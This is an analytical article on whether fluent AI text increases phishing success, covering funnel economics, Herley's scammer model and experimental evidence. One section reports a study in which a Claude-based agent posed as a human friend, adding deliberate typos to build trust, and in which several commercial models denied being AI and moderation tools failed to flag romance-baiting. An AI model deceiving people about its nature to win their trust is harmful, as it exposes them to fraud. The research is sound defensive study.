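# Does fluent writing make phishing more successful, and what does that say about AI uplift?

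## What phishing success means and how AI could change it

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to click a link, reveal a password, install something or send money. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that tracks these attacks, defines it more narrowly in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026), as a crime that uses both manipulation and technical tricks to steal identity data and account credentials. An attacker can send the same message to thousands of people (generic phishing) or write one for a particular person using facts about them (spear phishing). Phishing also happens through text messages, phone calls and QR codes, but most of the research is about email.

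Security advisers have long told the public to look for bad spelling and odd grammar as signs of phishing. Language models, AI systems such as GPT-4 or Claude that generate text, write clean prose in many languages at very little cost, so this warning sign seems to have gone. In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that attackers could now produce lures without the "translation, spelling and grammatical mistakes that often reveal phishing". The FBI made the same point in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), as did the security office at CU Anschutz, a university, in *AI-Powered Phishing Threats* (2026).

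Phishing doesn't necessarily work better just because spelling is no longer a useful warning sign, though many people conclude that it does. Attackers would succeed no more often if, for instance, the people who fell for phishing had never looked at the spelling. Some scammers may send implausible messages on purpose. Official warnings have also shifted away from spelling. NCSC left it out of its successor assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, and Europol, the EU's police agency, emphasized personalization, speed and scale in *The evolving threat landscape* (2026).

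### Four properties of a message

The popular claim conflates four things that an attacker can change separately. Fluency is correct, natural and well-organized language, regardless of the message's content. The pretext is the story that justifies the request, such as a password reset or a conference invitation. A trusted sender is a name or address that the recipient already has some reason to trust. Personalization is the use of true details about the recipient.

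In this example, an attacker wants the email password of Dana Ortiz, the fictional manager of a university chemistry lab. Each row below changes only one of the starting message's four properties.

| What changes | Sender | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unknown address | "Dear user, you mailbox are full. Click for fix." |
| Fluency | Unknown address | "Dear user, your mailbox is full. Click here to fix this." |
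| Pretext | Unknown address | "Dear user, you parking permit are expire. Click for renew." |
| Sender | University IT help desk | "Dear user, you mailbox are full. Click for fix." |
| Personalization | Unknown address | "Dear Dana Ortiz of Chemistry, you mailbox are full. Click for fix." |

Better grammar gives the attacker only the property in the second row. Ortiz may still wonder why a stranger is writing about her mailbox. The badly written note from the help desk might do better, since real colleagues make mistakes too. The properties also depend on one another. For example, a message about a full mailbox is reasonable from an IT department but strange from a florist.

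A language model can write fluently and suggest pretexts. Personalization requires facts about the target, which a person or program has to find. Appearing to be a trusted sender requires a stolen account or a look-alike web domain, which good prose can't provide. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 56 papers on phishing text from language models, that a model can also invent plausible details about a target when real ones are missing. They write that it is still unclear whether invented details persuade as well as true ones.

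A model that rewrites an email may correct the grammar, improve the story and add a deadline at the same time. If more people then click, the researcher knows that the new email works better, but not whether the grammar made the difference. Chen and colleagues found that most studies of phishing generation assess whether the output looks like plausible phishing, while fewer measure whether people click, disclose information or pay. They warn against treating fluent text as evidence of effective phishing.

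### From sending to harm

A phishing attack has several steps between sending a message and taking someone's money, and the attacker loses people at each one. The table follows 10,000 emails through these steps, using invented numbers. Each rate is a share of those that reached the previous step.

| Step | Symbol | Rate | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message delivered to the inbox | d | 80% | 8,000 |
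| Message opened | o | 50% | 4,000 |
| Link clicked | c | 10% | 400 |
| Credentials entered | s | 25% | 100 |
| Account compromised | a | 60% | 60 |
| Money lost | m | 50% | 30 |

If the attacker sends N messages, gains V on average from each success and spends K on the whole campaign, then

expected yield = N × d × o × c × s × a × m × V − K

With V at $200 and K at $1,000, the campaign brings in $6,000 and yields $5,000.

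The click rate is the share of recipients who open the link. It means little unless the writer states the base, because the same 400 clicks are 4% of emails sent, 5% of emails delivered and 10% of emails opened. Compromise is what the attacker gains after the click, such as a working password or access to a machine. The conversion rate is the share of clicks that end in money or access, and the writer has to say which, because 7.5% of these clicks end in money and 15% in access.

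Real figures for the later steps are scarce because banks and employers seldom publish them. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked with a large financial services company to track visits to live phishing pages for a year from October 2018. At least 7.42% of the visitors gave up their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. Stolen passwords also don't always open the account the attacker wants. In *Data breaches, phishing, or malware?*, Li, Ranieri and colleagues (2017) found that 25% of phishing victims had their current Google password exposed.

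If a better email doubled c from 10% to 20% and every other rate stayed the same, revenue would double to $12,000, and the yield would more than double because costs would not change. There are several reasons to doubt that the other rates would stay the same.

The extra clickers may differ from the original ones, because a more convincing email can draw in careful people who click, look at the web page and leave. If only 5% of the 400 new clickers enter a password, compared with 25% of the original 400, doubling the clicks raises the attacker's successes from 30 to 36 and revenue by 20%.

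Another is the capacity to cash out stolen accounts. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argued that the supply of stolen passwords isn't what limits bank fraud. A bank can reverse a transfer that needed only a password, so thieves rely on money mules, who receive the stolen money in their own accounts and forward it in an irreversible form. Mules are hard to recruit; Florêncio and Herley cite an estimate by the network company Cisco that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule. An attacker who can cash out only 30 accounts makes the same money from 60 working passwords as from 120. Their argument covers US consumer bank accounts in 2011, and it applies poorly to cryptocurrency or to messages that persuade an employee to pay a false invoice. The figure from Oest and colleagues doesn't contradict it, because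 a thief doesn't necessarily get to keep the money from a fraudulent transaction.

Some attackers need only one victim. NCSC describes phishing as an important source of initial access for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal an organization's data and demand payment. If each of n employees independently gives up access with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 300 employees, doubling p from 1% to 2% raises that chance only from 95% to 99.8%. With ten employees, the same change nearly doubles it, from 9.6% to 18.3%. So the same improvement in an email can greatly increase an attacker's chance of getting into a small office while barely changing it for a large company.

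Much of an attack's success also depends on factors other than the email. In data from Oest and colleagues, the average attack lasted 21 hours from first to last victim, and the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims. These large attacks got past browser warnings and other defenses, in some cases for months.

AI can also matter through factors other than c. Better wording might get more messages past filters, which would raise d. The FBI cites faster writing and translation, which raise N and lower the cost of each message. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also treats realistic content, targeting and automated infrastructure as separate effects. Europol reports that fraud centers use voice bots to screen victims before a human operator takes over, which saves effort at a much later stage. Such late-stage uses may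 be rare so far. In *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), an analysis of an underground fraud forum, only 8 of more than 1,000 AI-related events fell in the two stages where criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money.

### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers cannot commit fraud to see how well it works, so they measure something nearby.

Tasks in which people sort or rate emails are the easiest studies to run. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), each participant judged 85 legitimate and 84 phishing emails and gave a confidence score for every answer. Researchers can closely control what participants see in such a task, down to a single word, and including legitimate emails lets them distinguish people who can recognize phishing from people who distrust everything. But about half the messages were phishing, and the participants had no other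 work to do. People also grow more suspicious when they know they are being tested. *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (2026) tried to reduce that problem by showing its ten messages in a close imitation of a familiar email program, but it still had to ask participants whether each one was fraudulent. Sorting tasks therefore show what people can notice when they look for phishing, but not whether they would look during a busy workday.

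Surveys of stated intention ask what the recipient would do: click, reply, report, or ignore. They get closer to the decision that interests the attacker, and researchers can cheaply compare many versions of a message and ask people for their reasons. But the answers have no consequences, and people may not know what they would do or may prefer to look careful. Some researchers therefore record both intentions and behavior. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists an experiment that did this with 138 university members over eleven weeks. Chen and colleagues regard the link between judgment and action as poorly established in general. Someone may recognize a phishing email and click anyway, perhaps out of curiosity, or fail to recognize one but never get round to clicking.

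In simulated phishing, an employer or researcher sends harmless phishing emails to real inboxes. Recipients are at work, thinking about other things, and usually do not know which message is the test. If the sender assigns versions of an email at random, a difference in click rates is good evidence that whatever differed between the versions, such as the wording, affected whether people clicked. Some tests are large. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* describes one that covered all 25,579 email users at a South African institution.

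Figures from phishing simulations need careful interpretation. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) sent staff one simulated email a month throughout 2024, more than 13,000 in all, and counted clicks, downloads and submitted forms as unsafe behavior, so its rate should not be compared with a click rate. Everyone who fell for an email immediately received an explanation of the signs they had missed, so results from later months partly reflect that training. Employers also commonly let their own tests through the spam filter, which makes delivery look easier than it is for a criminal. Simulations end at the click or the login form, before any compromise or loss. To study those outcomes, researchers need records of real fraud, where the wording of the emails was not randomly assigned.

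### Uplift needs a baseline

Uplift is the difference AI makes to an attacker's success, cost or reach, compared with what the same attacker would manage without it. The message or method that AI is compared with is the baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether AI appears to help. Suppose an AI-written email gets 12% of recipients to click. A headline could accurately call that six times as good as a crude scam at 2%, barely better than a competent template at 11%, or worse than an expert's tailored message at 15%.

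AI developers use the term "uplift" in their own safety rules, with varying precision. Jackson and colleagues collected the thresholds at which companies would treat a model's hacking abilities as dangerous. Amazon counts uplift only "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Google's threshold refers to "sufficient uplift" with no stated baseline. Meta's threshold for large-scale fraud compares the cost with the black-market price of the same service, a baseline an economist could use.

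The popular claim about phishing takes as its baseline a crude scam, a generic message with broken grammar and a thin story. This baseline fits an attacker who writes poorly in the victim's language and has no other help. NCSC seems to have had such attackers in mind in 2024 when it forecast "significant uplift (from low base)" in social engineering for novices, but only "uplift" for organized criminals and states.

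But novices have other help. They can copy a genuine bank notice, which has already been proofread, or buy a ready-made phishing kit, which according to Oest and colleagues takes no technical knowledge to set up. A competent template is therefore the fairer baseline for much ordinary crime. Similarly, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of AI in cybercrime communities, reports that low-skilled offenders found little use for AI coding tools when they could get pre-made scripts.

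An expert's tailored message is the hardest baseline for AI to beat on clicks, but even matching it would be worrying. A skilled person may spend hours researching and writing to a single target, which limits spear phishing to targets worth that time. A model that did as well as the expert, or even slightly worse, but took only minutes would give that attacker no uplift in success per message. It would still save them a lot of time and let them target many more people.

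## Herley's model of why some scammers send implausible messages

A crude scam is a misleading baseline for measuring AI uplift if its sender could have written a better one but had a reason not to. The best-known argument that such a reason exists is in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), by Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft. Herley studied advance-fee fraud, in which a stranger promises a share of a fortune and then asks for payments to release it. Many people call this the Nigerian scam. The emails still mention Nigeria, even though the scam is so famous that doing so reveals the fraud.

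In Herley's model, sending the first email costs almost nothing, but the scammer has to correspond by hand with everyone who replies. If someone writes back for two weeks and then gets suspicious, the scammer has done a lot of work for no money. A scammer may therefore earn more from an email that most people find implausible, provided the few who still reply are much more likely to pay.

### The cost of people who never pay

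In Herley's model, a person is viable if pursuing them yields money. A population of N people contains M viable ones, so the victim density is D = M/N. The scammer makes a net gain of G from each viable person they pursue and loses C on each of the others they pursue.

Viable people whom the scammer pursues are true positives, and the true positive rate, tp, is their share of all viable people. False positives are people whom the scammer pursues in vain. The false positive rate, fp, is their share of everyone who isn't viable. The expected profit is then

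expected profit = N × [D × tp × G − (1 − D) × fp × C]

The first term is the money from people who pay, and the second is the effort wasted on people who don't.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a scammer emails a million people, 100 of whom would eventually pay, and pursues everyone who replies. Each success brings in $2,000, and each failed pursuit costs $20. Lure A is fairly plausible and draws replies from 50% of those who would pay and 1% of the rest. Lure B is cruder and draws replies from 30% of those who would pay and 0.05% of the rest.

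| | Lure A | Lure B |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people who reply | 50 | 30 |
| Others who reply | 9,999 | about 500 |
| Money from payers | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Wasted effort at $20 each | about $200,000 | about $10,000 |
| Profit at $20 per failed pursuit | about −$100,000 | about $50,000 |
| Profit at $1 per failed pursuit | about $90,000 | about $59,500 |

Lure A gets 19 times as many replies as the other lure, including more from people who would pay, so it would look much better in a study that counted responses. But it loses about $100,000. If a failed pursuit costs only $1, lure A is the better choice. The two lures earn the same when a failed pursuit costs about $4.20.

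### How selective a scammer should be

The same trade-off appears whenever someone has to sort cases into two groups. Engineers draw it as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. Suppose the scammer could score everyone by how promising they look and pursue only those above some threshold. A very strict threshold puts the scammer at the bottom left of the graph, with few victims and little wasted effort. Relaxing it moves the scammer up and to the right, until everyone is a target at the top right corner. The curve is steep at first and then flattens, because the best prospects come first and each further step adds fewer people who will pay for the same number who won't.

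Pursuing everyone means that both rates equal 1. It makes a profit only if D × G is greater than (1 − D) × C, which rearranges to

D > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable, for instance, pursuing everyone is profitable only if a success brings in more than 99 times what a failure costs. In the illustration, about 1% of people would have to be viable for pursuing everyone to be profitable, but only 0.01% are.

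A scammer who can't profit from everyone has to stop somewhere along the curve. Relaxing the threshold a little adds D × G × (the increase in tp) to income and (1 − D) × C × (the increase in fp) to costs. This is worth doing until the two amounts are equal, which happens where the slope of the curve is

slope = (1 − D)/D × C/G

For the two lures, the required slope is about 100 when a failed pursuit costs $20. Switching from B to A raises tp by 20 percentage points and fp by 0.95 points. That ratio, about 21, is below the required slope, so the switch loses money. If a failed pursuit costs $1, the required slope is 5 and the switch makes money.

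When viable people become rarer, the required slope rises and the scammer has to be stricter about whom to pursue. The number of victims therefore falls both because there are fewer viable people and because the scammer can profitably pursue only a smaller share of them. Herley worked through a case where a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and the scammer's score ranks a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time.

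| Viable share of the population | True positive rate | False positive rate | Victims per million people | People pursued per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.8% | 18.2% | 81,800 | 246,000 |
| 1% | 34.0% | 1.3% | 3,400 | 16,300 |

A tenfold drop in density cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24. At much lower densities, with gains at 100 times costs, going from one viable person in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims found by a factor of about 1,000. That figure depends on Herley's assumption that the scores follow bell curves, but the number of victims falls faster than density in all the cases he plots.

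Two practical problems push scammers to be even more selective. To recognize people who will pay, they need many examples of people who have paid, but they rarely find one when such people are scarce, which Herley calls a Catch-22. They can also run out of money. If one pursuit in 1,000 succeeds, a scammer has a 37% chance of finding nobody in the first 1,000 attempts, and would lose $20,000 if each attempt cost $20.

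### From Nigeria to typos

A mass emailer knows almost nothing about the recipients and can't score them. Herley proposed that the email can sort them instead, because recipients decide for themselves whether to reply. In an online catalog of scam emails, he found that 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries. Google already suggested "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed "Nigeria". Anyone who has seen the story before, looks it up or asks a sensible relative will drop out before taking up the scammer's time. Herley guessed that perhaps one person in 10,000 or 100,000, or fewer, would fall for the scam. He accepted that a less outlandish email would reach more of these people, as lure A does, but argued that it would earn less overall.

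Herley's paper doesn't discuss spelling, typos or grammar. His argument is about the story used as a pretext, and he credits the scammers with "mastery of a language that is non-native for a majority of Nigerians". Journalists extended the argument to typos almost at once. When the paper was new, Fox News reported that it explained scam emails "complete with typos". Business Insider's *There's A Reason Nigerian Scammers Are So Obvious In Their Emails*, an article about the book *Think Like a Freak*, called typos "a key part of the scam". It quotes a remark by Herley about people who don't fall off their chairs laughing, which fits a ridiculous story at least as well as bad spelling. A Quora answer that the Independent reprinted in *Let me ask you this* called the giveaways in the wording "completely deliberate".

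The claim then spread from advance-fee fraud to phishing in general. Citing Herley, Reid (2019), in *The clever reason scammers can't spell*, told staff and students at the University of St Andrews that scammers normally make spelling mistakes on purpose. But her post defined phishing by the usual examples, fake requests for account details and infected attachments, and Herley's reasoning is much weaker for these.

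Typos could still work as a filter, since the model applies to anything that puts people off, but they would have to put off a much smaller share of future payers than of other people. In the illustration, lure B loses 40% of the payers that lure A gets and 95% of everyone else. If it lost 95% of the payers too, the scammer would find two or three of them, earn about $5,000 and waste $10,000. Anyone who thinks that scammers benefit from typos therefore needs evidence of this difference between payers and other people. Experiments on spelling measure a simpler effect, the change in how many people respond.

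The mistakes also have more ordinary explanations. Deborah Schaffer, a linguist who has studied these emails, finds Herley's theory persuasive up to a point, but says in Dark Reading's *Will Generative AI Kill the Nigerian Prince Scam?* that many scammers "are doing their best" in a language they haven't mastered. Steinberg, a security writer, thinks some errors are deliberate, but two of his reasons are unrelated to gullibility. Misspelled keywords once got past some spam filters, and a message that impersonates an individual may seem more authentic with a few mistakes.

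A scammer called John, quoted in 2010 in Schneier on Security's *Interview with a Nigerian Internet Scammer*, said that junior "foot soldiers" found addresses and sent the first emails. Anyone who replied was passed up to someone with "better English", who built trust and collected identity documents, and then to someone who posed as a lawyer or shipping agent and asked for fees. This is only one man's account, but it supports Herley's premise that the labor-intensive work starts with the reply. It also suggests another explanation, that first emails may be badly written because gangs give the job to their least experienced members.

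### Does anyone choose the story for this reason?

The anthropologist Radu Umbres raised the most serious objection in Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* Herley counted the emails scammers send but had no data on which ones make money. Novices may be sending huge numbers of Nigerian stories that hardly ever work, while a few scammers with better stories make most of the profit. The early scams came from Nigeria and did well, so friends and relatives copied them, and the format spread to neighboring countries through family and ethnic ties. This would produce the pattern Herley found even if no scammer were trying to filter out skeptics.

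Umbres also pointed out that a Nigerian scammer has practical reasons to set his story in Nigeria. Some victims travel to check that the deal is real, and Umbres had heard of one who was met in government offices by a man posing as a minister, which would be hard to arrange in Romania. He suggested checking whether many scammers from elsewhere pretend to be Nigerian, since the filter would be their only obvious reason to take on these difficulties. But he admitted that even this could have other explanations, because Nigeria's reputation for oil wealth and corruption suits the story.

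Interviews with scammers give some support to his view. Tambe Ebot, Siponen and Topalli (2023), in *Towards a cybercontextual transmission model for online scamming*, found that experienced advance-fee scammers pass on beliefs that favor scamming to newer ones. That makes it more plausible that scammers copy each other's emails, although sharing beliefs doesn't necessarily mean sharing emails. Jenna Burrell, who interviewed scammers in internet cafes in Ghana, told Willamette Week's *Hotseat* that many felt they had to pose as women or play up to a caricature of Africans as orphans or victims. An African setting that appeals to a stereotype is meant to attract people. Burrell (2008), in *Problematic Empowerment*, had earlier described the dramatic tales of corruption and tragedy in West African scams as "strategic misrepresentation".

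Tambe Ebot and Siponen (2014) interviewed five professional scammers in Cameroon for *Toward a Rational Choice Process Theory of Internet Scamming*. The scammers planned their messages to be believable and changed their approach when it failed. However, they advertised pets and other goods online instead of sending mass emails. Someone who answers an advertisement for a puppy has already shown an interest in buying one, so these scammers had less need to filter respondents. Their interviews are therefore weak evidence about scammers who send mass emails.

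The copying and filtering explanations can both be true. If novices copy whichever emails seem to have made money, a story that filters well could spread without anyone understanding why it works. Herley would then be right that implausible stories are profitable, but wrong that scammers choose them for that reason. His Catch-22 makes a deliberate choice somewhat harder to believe, because a scammer who has met only a few payers can't tell which wording attracted them.

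The word "gullible" can also wrongly suggest that victims are stupid. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a blog post critical of Herley, cites earlier research that found victims were mainly well-educated Westerners such as professors, doctors and bankers. Dark Reading describes a Harvard professor who raised a six-figure sum from 35 friends, students and associates, supposedly for medical research, and sent all of it to scammers. This evidence doesn't refute the model, in which a viable person is simply someone who ends up paying.

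The model leaves out spam filters. John Hardin, who worked on the filtering program SpamAssassin, wrote in a comment on Schneier on Security's *Far-Fetched Scams Separate the Gullible from Everyone Else* (2012) that the comical nonsense in these emails makes them easy to detect automatically. A filter that blocks an email keeps it from both payers and skeptics. If each failed pursuit cost $5 in the illustration, lure A would earn about $50,000 and lure B about $57,500. B would no longer earn more than A if filters stopped 15% more of its emails than of A's.

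### Conversations and stolen passwords

The model applies best to scams that need a long conversation with each victim. Herley (2016) argued in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals who target ordinary internet users need either attacks whose costs scale or an efficient way to find viable targets. An advance-fee scammer needs the second.

A thief who collects passwords through a fake login page is mostly in the first case. Suppose Dana Ortiz, the lab manager with the supposedly full mailbox, clicks the link, gets suspicious and closes the page. The thief has lost nothing, because a web server handled her visit automatically. When C is zero, the second term of the profit equation disappears, so a cruder email can only reduce the number of victims. Lure A would earn $100,000 and lure B $60,000. Herley's 2012 paper gives spam as an example of an attack that costs almost nothing per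 person, so the attacker has little reason for restraint.

In Language Log's *Error-laden phishing attempts* (2015), a linguist analyzed an email from a fake IT help desk that asked for webmail logins. Its errors included "clickhere", stray punctuation and "faculty and staffs". Many readers told him that Microsoft research had explained such errors as deliberate. He replied that he knew the paper but didn't think it was relevant to this case. Herley's model supports his view, since the errors would have saved the sender no work.

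Password theft does have costs later, when the thief needs a money mule to empty a bank account. That gives thieves a reason to be choosy about accounts, but bad grammar is a poor way to choose them when the thief can log in and check the balance first. Invoice fraud is closer to Herley's case if the criminal has to correspond with an employee before any money moves.

### When software does the talking

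Language models could lower C, as Schneier and Raghavan argued early on in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023). They thought that the popular experiment of testing whether ChatGPT writes more persuasive phishing emails missed the real risk. The labor of talking people into paying limits human-run scams, but a model could hold hundreds or thousands of such conversations at once. They also expected a subtle, flexible scammer to find far more victims than the "king of Nigeria" emails did.

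In the illustration, this cuts the cost of a conversation from $20 to $1. The uplift from a more fluent opening message depends on that cost. A scammer who uses AI only to turn lure B into lure A, and still answers every reply by hand, goes from a profit of $50,000 to a loss of $100,000. If each conversation costs $1, the same improvement adds about $30,000 to the profit.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) looked at how far this has gone in romance-baiting. In these scams, the scammer spends weeks or months building a romance or friendship by text message, then steers the victim to a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of the scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, using trafficked workers. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, most of whom were low-level workers who had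 survived trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets and built up trust. Senior staff then took over to extract money.

The interviews support Herley's basic point that scammers have to ration their effort. Workers collected each target's age, job, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, and their team then dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. The opening message was typically a friendly text that seemed to have gone to a wrong number, so this filtering didn't require an absurd one. When workers are cheap enough, a scammer can start with a plausible lure and filter people during the conversation.

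All 34 insiders whom the team asked about AI from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers routinely pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, translated conversations or had the model polish their tone. Using it to let one worker talk to several victims at once was still at the pilot stage. No insider reported a scam that ran from start to finish without people, and the main reason they gave was that trafficked labor still cost less than model access. Gressel and colleagues expected that to change as model prices fell and police put more pressure on the compounds.

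Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment to test whether a model could do the trust-building. They enrolled 32 volunteers from a university community and its networks, but ten withdrew, leaving 22. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed both were human. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's software broke up long messages, delayed replies and deliberately added small typos to make it seem human, which is a different reason for typos from the one in the popular story.

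On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI partner, compared with 18% for the human partner. Volunteers also gave the AI higher overall trust scores (p = 0.007, meaning a difference this large would be very unlikely if the two were equally trusted) and sent it most of their messages. Some had moments of doubt, but nearly all of them decided they were talking to a person.

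This is good evidence that a 2025 model could keep up a warm, believable friendship for a week, but the comparison with humans is weaker. With 22 volunteers, the gap in app installations was about six people, and the two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool. The human partners were university recruits doing this as part of their jobs, without the months of practice a real scammer has. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

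The more important limitation for Herley's model is that the volunteers had agreed to chat every day. Real targets can stop answering at any time, and those who do so after taking up a lot of a worker's time are the false positives. The experiment shows that an AI model can do the work whose cost is C, but it didn't measure how much each failed conversation would cost or how many there would be. The insiders' remarks about price are better evidence on that, and they suggest that in 2024 and 2025 AI was helping workers more than it was replacing them.

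AI companies could try to keep this kind of automation difficult, but the safeguards that Gressel and colleagues tested did little. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic denied being AI in every trial when instructed to play a human. Three moderation tools correctly identified none of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. One of them, Llama Guard 3, caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and demands, unlike the friendly conversation in the early weeks of romance-baiting.

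Herley suggested cutting scammers' profits by giving them more false positives. According to Business Insider, he thought a chatbot would be ideal for this, since it could send replies that seem interested and waste the scammers' time. In the illustration, about 2,500 fake replies would wipe out lure B's profit when each failed pursuit costs the scammer $20. If AI cut that cost to $1, the scammer would switch to lure A, and defenders would need about 90,000 fake replies to wipe out the profit.

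## Experiments on spelling, sender and story

Typos matter only if readers react to them, whether or not scammers leave them in on purpose. The best test would randomly assign people to receive the same email with or without typos, then count the clicks. Researchers have come fairly close to this when testing a message's apparent sender and story, and they found large differences, but there is much less evidence on spelling.

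### Spelling and grammar

People say that language mistakes make them suspicious of an email. In *Oh, sh\*t! I actually opened the document!* (2024), a study of people reading suspicious emails in virtual reality headsets, participants found such mistakes as helpful a warning as an improbable request, and one called typos "a big red flag".

In *F for Fake*, Blythe, Petrie and Clark (2011) asked 224 people to tell ten phishing emails from ten genuine advertisements and charity appeals. They also asked the participants whether they would be suspicious of an official email with spelling or grammar mistakes. Those who said they were warier of mistakes were not significantly better at spotting the phishing.

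There are two reasons not to read too much into this. Most people agreed that mistakes were suspicious, so their answers didn't vary much. The phishing emails also came from a public archive in which bad spelling was less common than people might expect, and looking for typos doesn't help with an email that has none. Of 100 scams that the archive collected over a few days in October 2009, 38 had no obvious errors, about half had one or two, and 11 had three or more. Many of the correctly spelled emails contained text from real bank advertising, so criminals already had an easy source of fluent English 13 years before ChatGPT.

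Blythe and colleagues also interviewed eight blind people, who listen to their email through screen readers. Misspelled words that a sighted person might skim past sound garbled when read aloud, and the interviewees noticed them immediately. None of the sample scams fooled them. But in the survey, the 32 blind or partially sighted respondents did only about as well as everyone else, when they should have done better if noticing mistakes were a strong protection. That group is small, and the survey's respondents were unusually well educated.

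*Do Users Focus on the Correct Cues to Differentiate Between Phishing and Genuine Emails?* (Parsons, Butavicius and colleagues, 2015) found that irregular spelling or grammar helped distinguish phishing from genuine emails. So did how consistent and personal the message was and whether its links and sender seemed legitimate. But participants often relied on poor indicators, such as legal disclaimers, attractive design and the benefits the email promised.

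These studies compare different emails, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one feature. Even the clearest result in the survey by Blythe and colleagues has this problem. People were significantly worse at spotting the five phishing emails with logos than the five without, but the ten emails were different scams and may have differed in other ways. Williams and Polage (2018), in *How persuasive is phishing email?*, had more control because they designed their own 20 emails. They varied the design, whether the email threatened a loss or promised a reward, and whether it mentioned the Rio Olympics. They also told some participants about online scams beforehand. The design and the choice between threat and reward affected people's judgments, but the study didn't set out to test language errors.

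However, Blythe and colleagues cite two older investigations by the security researcher Markus Jakobsson, who concluded that spelling and design do matter when people judge whether a message is trustworthy. He also concluded that people consider whether a message is relevant to them before considering whether it is authentic. If so, some may decide to click before checking the grammar.

Judgment tasks probably exaggerate the effect of mistakes because they prompt people to look for them. In *The design of phishing studies*, only half of the 117 participants were told that the experiment was about phishing, and that half was significantly better at telling phishing from genuine email.

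The best evidence on real clicks comes from an experiment without a clean version for comparison. Diaz, Sherman and Joshi (2018), in *Phishing in an Academic Community*, sent three fake emails to students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, each to a different random group of 450. They put flaws in all three on purpose:

- A fake PayPal bill had a total that didn't add up, a Gmail address for the sender and a link containing the words "thisisnotmalware".
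- A prize notice linked to the university's spring festival misspelled the name of the headline singer and mentioned a survey by a different university.
- A warning from the IT department said that students would be "locked outof" their accounts, misspelled "privileges" and got the department's name wrong.

| Email | Opened | Clicked | Clicks as a share of emails sent | Opened but didn't click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
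| PayPal bill | 409 | 201 | 45% | 208 |
| Festival prize | 419 | 349 | 78% | 70 |
| IT warning | 418 | 191 | 42% | 227 |

These rates are far higher than in most company tests. Automatic link checkers may have added some false clicks, but they can't easily account for the difference between subjects. Among students who opened the PayPal email, 74% of those in arts, humanities and social science clicked, compared with 20% of those in engineering and IT.

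Even without a clean version for comparison, the last column puts an upper limit on how much the flaws could have mattered, because correcting the text could only have won over students who opened the email and didn't click. There were 70 of them for the festival prize, so perfect writing could have increased clicks by at most 20%. Clicks on the other two emails could at most have roughly doubled. These limits assume that the flaws put off every one of those students, and the flaws included wrong addresses and false details as well as language errors.

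No published field experiment seems to have randomized language errors alone. Without one, nobody can say whether correcting the mistakes in a typical phishing email raises its click rate by 5% or 50%, and the claim that AI makes phishing more successful by making it fluent depends on the size of that effect.

Running one wouldn't be especially difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between click rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, the number of people who need to receive each version is about

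n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 10% of people click on a phishing email without mistakes and 8% click on the same email with mistakes, an experiment would need to send each version to about 3,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A large employer could run this experiment in one of its regular phishing tests. Testing several kinds of email would be worthwhile, since typos may matter more in some than in others.

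### The sender

For *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic and colleagues sent harmless phishing messages to university students. They used data from online social networks to identify the students' friends, and made some of the messages appear to come from a friend. According to *Deceit and Deception*, another study of phishing, 80% of students fell for the message when it seemed to come from a friend, compared with 16% when it didn't. The 80% figure is usually given as 72%. With either figure, a friend's name made the attack more than four times as successful.

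An attacker would find that experiment harder to copy today. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) describes how email systems now check whether a message came from the domain it claims. Attackers can still use stolen accounts, which pass these checks, or look-alike addresses.

A look-alike address works only on people who don't examine it closely. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), a laboratory study, 64% of participants who weren't fooled by the phishing said they had looked at the sender's address, compared with 36% of those who were fooled. Careful people may look at more parts of every email, so this doesn't prove that checking the address protected them. Some participants noticed something suspicious but trusted the email anyway.

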